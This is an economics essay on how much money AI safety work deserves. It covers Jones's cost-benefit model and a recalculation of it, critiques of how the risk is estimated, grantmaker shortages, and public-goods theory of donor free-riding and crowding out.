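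Pandemic agencies also know more precisely what they are buying than AI safety funders do. A regulator can test whether a vaccine is safe and effective, and BARDA can count approvals. In fiscal 2025, BARDA helped bring ten newly licensed products to approval, against a target of four. No regulator can yet certify that a method will keep a much more capable AI system under control. A government could offer to pay for a testing tool that detects specified faults, but it would struggle to write a contract for "alignment" that a company could not satisfy with superficial work.

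Routine sales between pandemics help vaccine makers keep their factories and staff ready. Some AI safety work has customers too, since businesses pay for reliable products, but there is no routine market for preparing to contain an AI system that escapes its developer's control. AI tests also become outdated faster than vaccine factories. The vaccine study assumes that factories lose 8 percent of their value a year, while researchers may learn little from an AI test about models released a year later. A stockpile is therefore a poor model for AI testing, which needs skilled people working continuously.

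AI safety has one financial advantage over pandemic preparedness, because advanced AI comes from a small number of identifiable companies with large revenues, and governments can require them to pay for at least some of the work. A natural virus has no manufacturer, so taxpayers and donors must pay for most of the preparation that ordinary vaccine sales do not cover.

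## Estimating how much spending is justified

Donors will probably give AI safety about $900 million in 2026. Whether that is too little depends on how much reducing the risk is worth and how much an extra dollar would reduce it. Economists have standard methods for valuing a lower risk, but they can only guess what the extra dollar would do. Their estimates of the right budget therefore range from zero to more than a quarter of national income.

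### What removing a risk is worth

American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million and prevent one death on average.

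A 1 percent risk of death is a thousand times larger, so removing it is worth $100,000 to each person ($10 million × 0.01). That is more than a year's American GDP per head, about $85,000. People could still afford it because the spending would protect all their remaining years, perhaps forty, and they could spread the cost. Paid over two decades, it would be $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP.

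Eliminating the risk entirely would be worth at most $100,000 per person. The right budget also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and returns usually fall as spending rises. Suppose the first $1,000 per person cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and each further $1,000 cuts it by half as much as the one before. A cut of 0.01 points is worth $1,000, so the fifth $1,000, which cuts the risk by 0.0125 points, is barely worth spending, and the sixth, which cuts it by about 0.006 points, is not. The best budget is therefore $5,000 per person, a twentieth of the $100,000, which would leave most of the risk in place.

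In computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to controls on AI agents and notes that the best investment is often far lower. If the result also held for a 1 percent risk of extinction, it would cap spending at about $37,000 per person over the whole period of danger.

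### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models this trade-off. He took the idea from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones does not argue that 4 percent was the right amount.

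In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of several years. The person chooses x to maximize:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of life if the danger passes, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until one more dollar of lost consumption hurts exactly as much as the lower risk helps. Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

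s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The elasticity, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life, v, is $10 million, or about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious guess for η and 1 percent for the risk, δ. Multiplying the three gives the share of income to spend, s, as 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP. The result would be the same if the risk were a tenth as large and the elasticity ten times as large.

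For a more exact result, Jones has to specify how the risk falls:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. No amount of money can remove more than a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly spending removes that part. The baseline rests on these assumptions:

- The risk is 1 percent, and money could remove at most half of it.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.
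- The danger arrives in ten years. A 40-year-old with 40 years left today will then have 30, so a life is worth $7.5 million at that point, before a discount of 1 percent a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these numbers, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent.

### A check on the costs

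The baseline result conflicts with the simple calculation it started from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire 1 percent would be worth only $100,000. The equations appear to include all ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people pay.

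Jones kept the same assumptions in a talk in August 2025. On one slide, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That would mean paying $85,000 per person for protection worth $25,000.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column gives Jones's published results, and the right-hand column recalculates them from the same equations, counting every year of spending as a cost.

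| Assumption changed | Published optimum (% of GDP a year) | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0 |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable part | 7.2 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable part | 12.5 | 0 |
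| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 4.9 |

The recalculated baseline is zero because even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 42 cents' worth of protection. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the next decade exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent risk, the best share is 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and at 10 percent it is 15.8 percent, which matches Jones's published baseline for spending. Enormous spending is therefore still justified for anyone who puts the risk at 5 percent or more, but not for someone who accepts all of Jones's baseline assumptions.

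Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent and the avoidable fraction from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In 33 percent of runs the best budget was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 percent, the best budget was zero in only 13 percent of runs. If every year's cost were counted, a rough calculation suggests that the best budget would be zero in more than four fifths of the original runs.

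### What the next billion would have to achieve

A zero in the table is weak evidence that donors' roughly $900 million is too much. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth billion, but a field that has barely begun may still have cheap and valuable work to do. The short formula allows for that because it assumes each 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by the same proportion, however small the budget. With all ten years of cost counted, it gives 0.18 percent of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. That much spending would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.96 percent, but the gain would still exceed the cost.

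The two versions of the model differ mainly in how much early spending can achieve, and there are no data to settle that. A break-even calculation does not require choosing a curve. The United States has about 340 million people, whose lives together are worth $3.4 quadrillion at the official value. An extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. To break even, a program of $100 billion a year for ten years would have to lower it by about 0.03 percentage points, for instance from 1 percent to 0.97 percent.

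In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending that $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, "straightforward to justify". In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones suggested at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Jones also told Gilson (2026) that nobody can name the exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is plausible because the effect required to break even is small, but the break-even calculation doesn't show that spending $100 billion would achieve it.

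Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach an even larger number in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to exchange a future with risky AI for one in which AI is certain to bring abundance. The share is at least 10 percent even at the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI threatens humanity. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they assume the payment removes all of the risk, so the 10 percent, like the $100,000, is an upper limit on what safety is worth.

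### A case without future generations

All these sums leave out people who have not been born, so they would look far too low under Bostrom's argument about the value of the whole future. Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that this kind of reasoning, known as longtermism, is the wrong basis for public policy, though they want governments to do much more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

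They object that the longtermist argument would justify too much. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk outweighs thousands of deaths today. A government that reasoned this way would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk, for example by building many refuges in which a few people might survive. Voters would not accept those sacrifices, so a democratic government cannot adopt the principle that requires them.

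Shulman and Thornley propose that governments apply the cost-benefit tests they already use for roads and medicines. A program that lowered the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion, not counting anyone born later. Citizens may also want to pay extra for humanity's long-term survival, as they pay to preserve wilderness they will never visit, and governments can add as much as citizens are actually willing to give up.

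The argument can persuade officials with different views about the distant future, and it sets a limit on spending. It probably persuades voters less, because few are moved by benefit-cost ratios. Cost-benefit analysis needs the same two inputs as Jones's model, the size of the risk and the effect of the money. Shulman and Thornley show that if the risk is reasonably large and the money reasonably effective, spending can be justified without giving heavy weight to future people.

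### How far the risk estimates can be trusted

Economists rely on surveys to estimate the existential risk from AI because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, and their average was above 10 percent.

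In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives several reasons to distrust such survey answers. People handle small probabilities badly, they are overconfident, and the framing of a question changes what they say. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and asked how much to worry instead of analyzing particular risks. The survey estimates may also refer to a longer period than Jones's ten years, and a 5 percent risk spread over a century would justify much less spending this decade.

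One reply is that the spending can be justified even if the estimated risk is much lower. If the risk is 0.1 percent, a $10 billion budget pays for itself by reducing that risk by 1/340. But a reader who puts the risk at one in ten million can reasonably reject even this argument, and no survey will prove that estimate wrong.

Uncertainty about the probability can also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari suggests that a cautious government might choose the budget that does least badly under the worst plausible estimate, which is usually a larger one if money would still help in that case. According to Econlib, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in his work on climate change that some outcomes are so disastrous that ordinary cost-benefit analysis should not apply to them, however unlikely they are. Taken literally, his argument sets no upper limit on spending, which is the fault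 Shulman and Thornley find in longtermism. Lashkari also suggests revising the budget as evidence about the danger arrives, which is easier to put into practice.

### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

The $10 million figure comes from decisions about ordinary hazards such as car and plane accidents, and Jones's method multiplies it by the number of people alive. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that people value protection from extinction this way in practice. She tests the assumption on asteroids, the only extinction risk for which there are both decent probability estimates and a budget.

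The United States has a program to find and deflect dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the chance of a strike that would kill all or much of the American population at about 2.4 in a million each year and guesses that the program has halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation (1.2 in 100,000 × 340 million). The program cost at most $3 billion, so the government acted as if each life were worth about $750,000, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

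If that lower value is right, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $7,500 per person. To be justified, $1 billion for AI safety must then lower the risk by 1 in 255,000 instead of 1 in 3.4 million, which is harder but far from impossible. Chevalier also offers reasons to think the asteroid budget is too low and therefore a poor guide. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defense should be a top priority for the space agency, and only 9 percent thought the agency shouldn't do it at all. People may also find very small probabilities hard to judge. Past spending is weak evidence of how much a government should spend, although it helps predict future spending.

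Counting deaths also leaves out disasters that kill nobody, such as the mass unemployment and concentration of political and economic power that Lashkari mentions. These would need separate estimates, and some of the spending to prevent extinction might do nothing about them.

Donors face a stricter comparison than governments. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), used Jones's figures to argue that spending is over a thousand times too low. A reader objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the official American value of a life. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who value the lives of their own citizens.

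That answers the objection for a finance ministry but not for a philanthropist who values all lives equally. If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. To save as many in expectation among the world's 8 billion people, the same money would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000, which is 85 times the reduction needed to pass the American government's own test. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller, which is why longtermism matters more to donors' choices than to the public case for spending.

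### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much AI safety spending lowers the risk of extinction, and Jones's slides describe the simple calculation as "incomplete so far" for that reason. Lashkari adds that it isn't clear what counts as mitigation. A vaccine factory is separate from the disease it protects against, but most proposals for making AI safer also change how fast companies develop it. Slowing development could reduce the risk with little direct spending but a large loss of output, and a model with a single variable for spending can't represent that choice.

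Funders therefore judge each grant by what the marginal (next) dollar would achieve, which may be quite different from the average for dollars already spent. Even if the grants that started a research group were very good value, the next grant may fund a project the group had ranked twentieth.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) made a specific claim about the margin. It said that Coefficient could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. There were four reasons:

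- Good Ventures passes over some promising work, including some conservative policy groups.
- Policy groups are more credible with several funders, and European groups benefit from European ones.
- Independent donors can correct Coefficient's mistakes. It admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive.
- The whole field had too little money. Philanthropists gave roughly 20 times as much to limiting climate change.

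Coefficient had an interest in the answer because the article invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. It also did not publish the calculations behind the multiple. The claim is relative to the benefit of the marginal Good Ventures grant, and if that benefit is very small, five times as much is still small.

The second reason on the list has the clearest mechanism. Many organizations want only a minority of their money to come from one donor, so an outside dollar can "unlock" about one more from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar elsewhere, so the match helps to the extent that the organization uses the dollar better than the other recipient would have.

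The field's total has grown by more than half in a year, and some of the funding gaps that Coefficient offered to new donors have probably closed since October 2025. But Moskovitz's money now also reaches grantees through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which does not help a group that wants a different backer. In May 2026, a senior member of Coefficient's AI staff still described money from other sources as scarcer than Coefficient's.

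### Whether the field can absorb more

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can use well, given its people, organizations and computing power. In 2026 the shortage of grantmakers, the people who choose grants, became an obvious limit. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient (writing as lukeprog, 2026) expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient had closed one call for proposals because its staff needed the time to find founders for new organizations.

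The post was a job advertisement, but staffing figures support its claim. A colleague, JulianHazell (2026), put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60 in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety, including support staff, or one for every $13 million if it spends $1 billion. FAR.AI accepts applications only from researchers nominated by trusted experts because it cannot evaluate more, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

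The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, responded to the advertisement by naming five established organizations that could each use an extra $10 million and asking why Coefficient needed more staff to send it. Another skeptical commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers, many of them at companies that need no grants, and about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He took this as a sign that some grantmakers should do research instead.

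lukeprog gave several explanations for the unfilled gaps. Some groups were waiting for other donors to diversify their funding, and others had only recently become able to use more or were in the queue for review. Some could do useful work with extra money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard. The last explanation matters most for the marginal dollar. It means that the largest funder was already turning down work it thought beneficial, in the hope of finding something better. Another Coefficient grantmaker answered Abramovitch that staff spend much of their time creating organizations that don't exist yet, so the number of people already in the field is a poor guide to how many grantmakers it needs.

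Both sides can be right, because they describe different ways to spend. Larger grants to groups with good records take little staff time, and funders could perhaps spend tens of millions of dollars this way quickly. New organizations take much more work, and they need founders, whom lukeprog called another bottleneck. By mid-October 2026 Coefficient listed no open jobs but was still looking for founders, so it may have filled its vacancies and now be limited by a shortage of founders.

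Grant applications provide similar evidence at a much smaller scale. In grantmaking.ai's $1 million round, reviewers endorsed 58 projects that the round could not afford to fund. Funding them all at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. Small projects were therefore short of money, but closing the gap would take a fraction of 1 percent of what donors gave in 2026. Reviewers did not endorse 490 of the 581 applications, so the large number of applicants is not evidence that many more projects deserve funding.

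Funders are also making decisions late. Schmidt Sciences, for example, missed its summer 2026 target for announcing the winners of two research calls. Some funders have found ways to judge more applications without hiring. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants, and has raised the program's combined budget from $4 million to about $20 million. JulianHazell thought funders were investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier, which gets money out sooner but leads to more bad grants.

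None of these arrangements would bring the field near the budgets in Jones's model. If a researcher costs $1 million a year including computing power, $100 billion would employ 100,000 people, about 70 times Abramovitch's estimate of the present workforce. A field that doubled every two years would need about 12 years to reach that size, but Jones assumes the danger will arrive within ten. Spending more on computing power per researcher, or on AI systems that do part of the research, could use the money faster. Otherwise, a government that accepted the cost-benefit case would have to spend its first few billion dollars on training researchers and on people who can judge their work.

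## Why voluntary funding falls short

Donors can choose their grants well and still fund far too little AI safety work. Each donor weighs the cost of a grant against the benefits they care about, which may be a small part of the grant's value to everyone. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Their simplest model explains why AI safety depends on a few billionaires, but some of the model's other predictions are wrong.

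### The right amount of a public good

Each buyer of bread can decide how many loaves to buy. A public good comes in one quantity for everybody, so people need a rule for how much of it to provide. The American economist Paul Samuelson worked out that rule in 1954, in a paper that took up only two and a half pages, according to Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. A society should keep adding to the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals its marginal cost:

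MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

If another round of safety tests costs $1 million, and each of 10 million people would pay 20 cents for the extra protection, the tests are worth $2 million to them in total, so somebody should run them. But nobody will pay $1 million for protection that is worth 20 cents to them.

A government can't use Samuelson's rule to find out how large the benefits are. When asked, people have a reason to understate them if their taxes depend on the answer, and to exaggerate them if somebody else will pay.

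### What people give on their own

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyzes how a public good is funded without a government. Each person divides their wealth between private consumption and gifts to the public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own gift.

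For example, suppose 100 people have 1 unit of wealth each, and each wants to maximize:

ln(own consumption) + ln(total public good)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. A person's marginal benefit from the public good is their own consumption divided by the total amount of the good. A unit costs 1, so people keep giving until their own consumption equals that total. If each person gives g, then 1 − g = 100g, so each gives about 0.0099 and the total is about 0.99.

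Samuelson's rule gives an efficient total of 50. The sum of the 100 marginal benefits is the group's private consumption divided by the total public good, which equals 1 when the group spends half its wealth on each. Everyone would be much better off, because they would give up about half of their consumption for fifty times as much of the public good. But a person who gave 0.5 while the others kept giving 0.0099 would lose about half of their consumption and raise the total only to 1.48.

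The shortfall grows with the size of the group. Two people with the same wealth and preferences would provide two thirds of the efficient amount, ten would provide 18 percent, and 100 would provide 2 percent.

In this example, the efficient total is half of the group's wealth, whoever owns it. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, shows that this is a special case. When some people care more about the public good than others, the efficient total rises as those who care more become richer. So the right amount of AI safety work may depend partly on how a society distributes its income.

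### Why the richest donor pays

If one of the 100 people instead has 10 units of wealth, that person gives 5 and consumes the other 5. Another unit of the public good is then worth only 0.2 units of consumption to each of the other 99 (their consumption of 1 divided by total giving of 5), so they give nothing. The efficient total is 54.5, half of the group's combined wealth of 109.

The rich donor has raised the total fivefold but still provides only 9 percent of the efficient amount. The next unit would cost 1 and be worth 20.8 to the group. The donor stops because only 1 of that 20.8 goes to the donor.

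The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that whoever gains most from a public good tends to bear a disproportionate share of its cost. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), he called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". "Exploitation" is a strong word, since the donor in the example still consumes five times as much as anyone else.

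In larger groups, the cost falls on even fewer people. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, cite a 1988 result by the economist James Andreoni that only the richest person gives when there are many potential contributors. AI safety philanthropy fits this prediction fairly closely. Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made about 72 percent of the philanthropic grants counted for 2025.

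Small donors do give, contrary to the model's prediction. In 2025, 2,171 people contributed $1.5 million to a public fund run by Longview Philanthropy, an average of about $690 each. But that was less than 0.3 percent of what philanthropists gave to AI safety that year, so the model is nearly right about where the money comes from.

Critics of Mancur Olson note that a large group can also do better than a small one, because it is more likely to include a few people who care enough and can afford to pay. The example supports them, since one rich member gives five times as much as 100 equal members did. Dividing the same 109 units equally would cut the total given from 5 to about 1.08. *Guest editor's introduction* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this result among the surprises of the 1986 paper. The result is a weak argument for inequality, because even 5 is far below the efficient amount.

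The model also assumes that donors count only their own benefit, while many AI safety donors want to help everyone. Such a donor would give more but could not close the gap alone. Even if the rich person in the example gave away all 10 units, the total would be less than a fifth of 54.5. Alexander Berger estimates new AI philanthropy at roughly $40 billion a year across all causes. That is less than the $56 billion a year that Charles Jones's short formula justifies for AI safety in the United States, even after counting every year's cost.

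### When the government pays too

If a government starts paying for a public good, donors may give less, which economists call crowding out. The table shows how the rich donor in the example responds to different taxes when the government spends all the revenue on the public good.

| Tax | Amount raised | Donor's gift | Total public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.02 from each of the other 99 | 1.98 | 4.01 | 5.99 |
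| 1 from the donor | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1 from each of the other 99 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| 0.2 from each of the other 99 | 19.8 | 0 | 19.8 |

With the tax of 0.02, the donor still gives until private consumption equals total funding for the public good, but the government now provides 1.98 of that total. So 10 − g = g + 1.98, and the gift falls to 4.01. Half of the tax money replaces private giving, but everyone gains. The 99 lose 2 percent of their consumption and get 20 percent more of the public good, while the donor gets more private consumption and more of the public good.

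If the 99 handed their combined 1.98 to the donor, the donor would have 11.98 and give half of it away, so the total would also reach 5.99. Faias and colleagues describe a proof by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler that such a transfer from people who don't give to someone who does can leave everybody better off.

A tax of 1 on the donor leaves total spending at 5, because the donor treats the government's spending as a replacement for part of the gift and gives 4 instead of 5. Bergstrom and colleagues proved a similar result for small transfers of wealth among people who all give. The tax raises total spending only when it takes more than the donor would have given anyway. A tax of 6, for example, would raise the total to 6.

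Crowding out ends when public spending is large enough. In the example, the donor stops giving once taxes on the others raise 10 units, and every further unit adds a full unit to total funding. Crowding out is therefore a better argument against a small public program than against a large one. In AI safety, governments spend much less than donors, so if donors behaved as the model assumes, new public money would replace some of their giving.

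### What happened when charities received grants

The best evidence on crowding out comes from ordinary charities. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities. More than half provided human services, and the others worked on housing, food, employment, crime and community improvement. The charities received an average of about $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants.

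Comparing grants and donations directly is misleading because the same event can raise both. After a hurricane, for instance, governments and private donors both give more money to shelters. In the raw comparison, an extra $1,000 in grants is associated with about $25 more in donations, which makes it look as if grants don't crowd out donations at all.

Andreoni and Payne used the seniority of each state's members of Congress to separate the effect of grants on donations from the effect of local need. Seniority affects how much grant money charities in the state receive but gives donors no direct reason to change their gifts. They estimated that private donations fell by about three quarters of the grant amount.

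The reason was a surprise. Donors did not give less because the government was paying. Charities that received grants spent less on fundraising, and each dollar they cut had been bringing in more than $5. Andreoni and Payne break down the effect of an extra $1,000 grant as follows:

| Effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donors' direct response to the grant | +$45 |
| Donations lost because of less fundraising | −$772 |
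| **Change in private donations** | **−$727** |
| Saving on fundraising | +$137 |
| **Net gain to the charity, including the grant** | **$410** |

The estimate is imprecise, partly because congressional seniority is a fairly weak predictor of grants. The 95 percent range for lost donations runs from about $180 to more than $1,300 per $1,000 of grants. The result also depends on which charities are in the sample. Leaving out one type at a time gives estimates between 55 and 77 percent. Adding environmental groups raises the estimate to 126 percent, with more than a quarter of the loss coming directly from donors.

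Many earlier studies had found little or no crowding out, probably in part because of the hurricane problem. When Payne corrected for this problem in a 1998 study, her estimate of crowding out rose from zero to around 50 percent.

These findings apply only partly to AI safety, and there seems to be no comparable study of the field. Few AI safety groups depend on mailing appeals to thousands of households. Most of their money comes from a handful of foundations whose staff keep track of what other funders do. Cuts in fundraising should therefore matter less than they did for the charities in the study, and donors' direct reactions could matter more.

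When the government funds one laboratory, a foundation can move its own grant to another. The first laboratory then loses private money, but total private funding for the field stays the same. Andreoni and Payne measured how much each charity lost, so their results cannot show how much of that money went to similar work elsewhere.

### Why real donors depart from the model

*On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) objected that the model's basic assumption, that donors care about their own gifts only because these add to the total, has "untenable implications". One is that givers with the same preferences end up with the same private consumption. If two people in the example have 10 and 8 units and the other 98 have 1 each, the person with 10 gives 4, the person with 8 gives 2, and both are left with 6. Real philanthropists with very different fortunes do not live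 on the same amount.

The usual fix is to assume that people also enjoy giving, which economists call a "warm glow". If the rich donor in the example also values ln(own gift), the gift rises from 5 to 6.67. The tax of 0.02 on each of the other 99 people now lowers it by only 0.29, so crowding out falls from 50 percent to 14 percent. Even the tax of 1 on the donor adds a little to the total, because the donor values giving personally and so cuts the gift by less than 1.

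Donors also care what the money buys. A government testing center cannot replace a group that lobbies for stricter laws, so a donor to that group has little reason to stop giving when the center's budget grows. Government spending should crowd out donations most where both would fund nearly the same thing, such as university research on alignment.

The basic model also assumes that people know how much money everyone else has and how much they will give. Barbieri and Malueg show that when people don't know each other's incomes, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Donors to AI safety face similar uncertainty because they cannot tell which gaps the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants have filled.

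Some donors try to draw in other people's money. According to Manifund, the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders gave another $10 million. This condition makes sense for a donor who worries that others will give less if he gives first. A donor who simply treated other people's gifts as replacements for his own would have no reason to set it.

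### Why AI companies spend too little on safety

A company faces much the same choice as a donor. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million in harm: $8 million to the company, $12 million to its rivals and $80 million to the public. The benefit to society would be ten times the cost, but the company would lose $2 million by paying for the project alone. The company and its rivals would gain by sharing the cost, even if they cared only about their own losses, because the project would prevent $20 million in harm to them.

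AI companies have been slow to share the cost of safety research. In October 2023 the members of the Frontier Model Forum set up an AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+" for outside research. The fund distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025, announced no new grantees in 2026, and now appears to be winding down. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent $10 million on capital investment about every 14 minutes. The companies spend far more on their own safety teams, but the fund is a fair indication of how little they have jointly paid for research that anyone can use.

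Other company gifts also come with commercial interests. In September 2026 Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data from human experts, promised $5 million for safety research. Small start-ups may apply only if they do not sell training data, so Mercor will not fund its direct competitors.

An AI company's incentive to work on safety also depends on what its rivals do. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian treats the reliability of a shared system as a public good and notes that each person's effort depends on what the others do. If the total effort of AI companies determines the risk, each has less reason to work on safety when its rivals already do a lot. The others also gain little by being more careful if the least careful company determines the risk.

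Testing also takes time. If two companies both delay their models by two months, neither may lose customers to the other, but if only one delays, it could lose many. Each may then release early even though both would prefer to wait. Tsoy's model gave a more hopeful result, with competition pushing companies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. Both effects can occur together, because competition encourages safety work that customers notice when they choose a product but discourages safety work that customers experience mainly as a later release.

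### What makes safety pay

Some safety work does pay for itself, because a developer known for reliable products may win contracts that a careless one would lose. Publishing part of this work costs little once the company has done it, so outsiders sometimes get a public good from work the company did for its own benefit.

Companies can also reserve a benefit for those that contribute, which Mancur Olson called a selective incentive. He argued that large groups rarely act together without one, but small groups can use them too. For example, developers outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange information on threats do not receive the warnings.

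The threat of lawsuits can make a company count harm to outsiders as its own cost if the victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay. Ordinary accidents may meet both conditions, but catastrophes do not, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. The American government values a life at about $10 million, so 150,000 deaths would be a loss of $1.5 trillion, as much as Anthropic was worth when it listed. Liability alone gives even a company of that size no extra reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse.

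Reputation likewise gives companies the most reason to prevent failures that the public can see and attribute to one of them. An accident could also turn the public against the whole industry, and the careless company would then bear only part of the damage. These incentives therefore give companies much more reason to fund reliability, security and the prevention of familiar harms than work on rare disasters or on methods that every developer could copy.

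### Giving in 2026 as a test of the theory

Philanthropic spending on AI safety will probably rise from about $566 million in 2025 to about $900 million in 2026. That growth seems odd if donors free ride.

Fast growth in giving is poor evidence that the shortfall is shrinking, because in the model giving can grow while the gap stays the same or widens. If the rich donor's wealth doubles from 10 to 20, the gift doubles from 5 to 10, but the efficient total also rises, from 54.5 to 59.5, so the gap remains 49.5. If instead everyone comes to care twice as much about the public good, the gift rises from 5 to 6.67, the efficient total rises to 72.7, and the gap widens to 66. Something like both changes may have happened in 2026, as AI shares made some donors richer and the attack on Hugging Face made the danger easier to imagine.

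A better test is whether donors give less when others give more. If a second person in the example also had 10 units, the first would cut their gift from 5 to 3.33. Something similar happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Tallinn was the only funder until Moskovitz joined the 2026 main round. Moskovitz is paying $29.0 million of that round. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million, close to the $34.3 million the fund recommended the year before.

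Going by these figures, there was hardly any crowding out. The round had been expected to distribute only $14 million to $28 million, and Tallinn's share alone exceeded that range. He might have given even more if Moskovitz had given nothing, so one case cannot settle the question.

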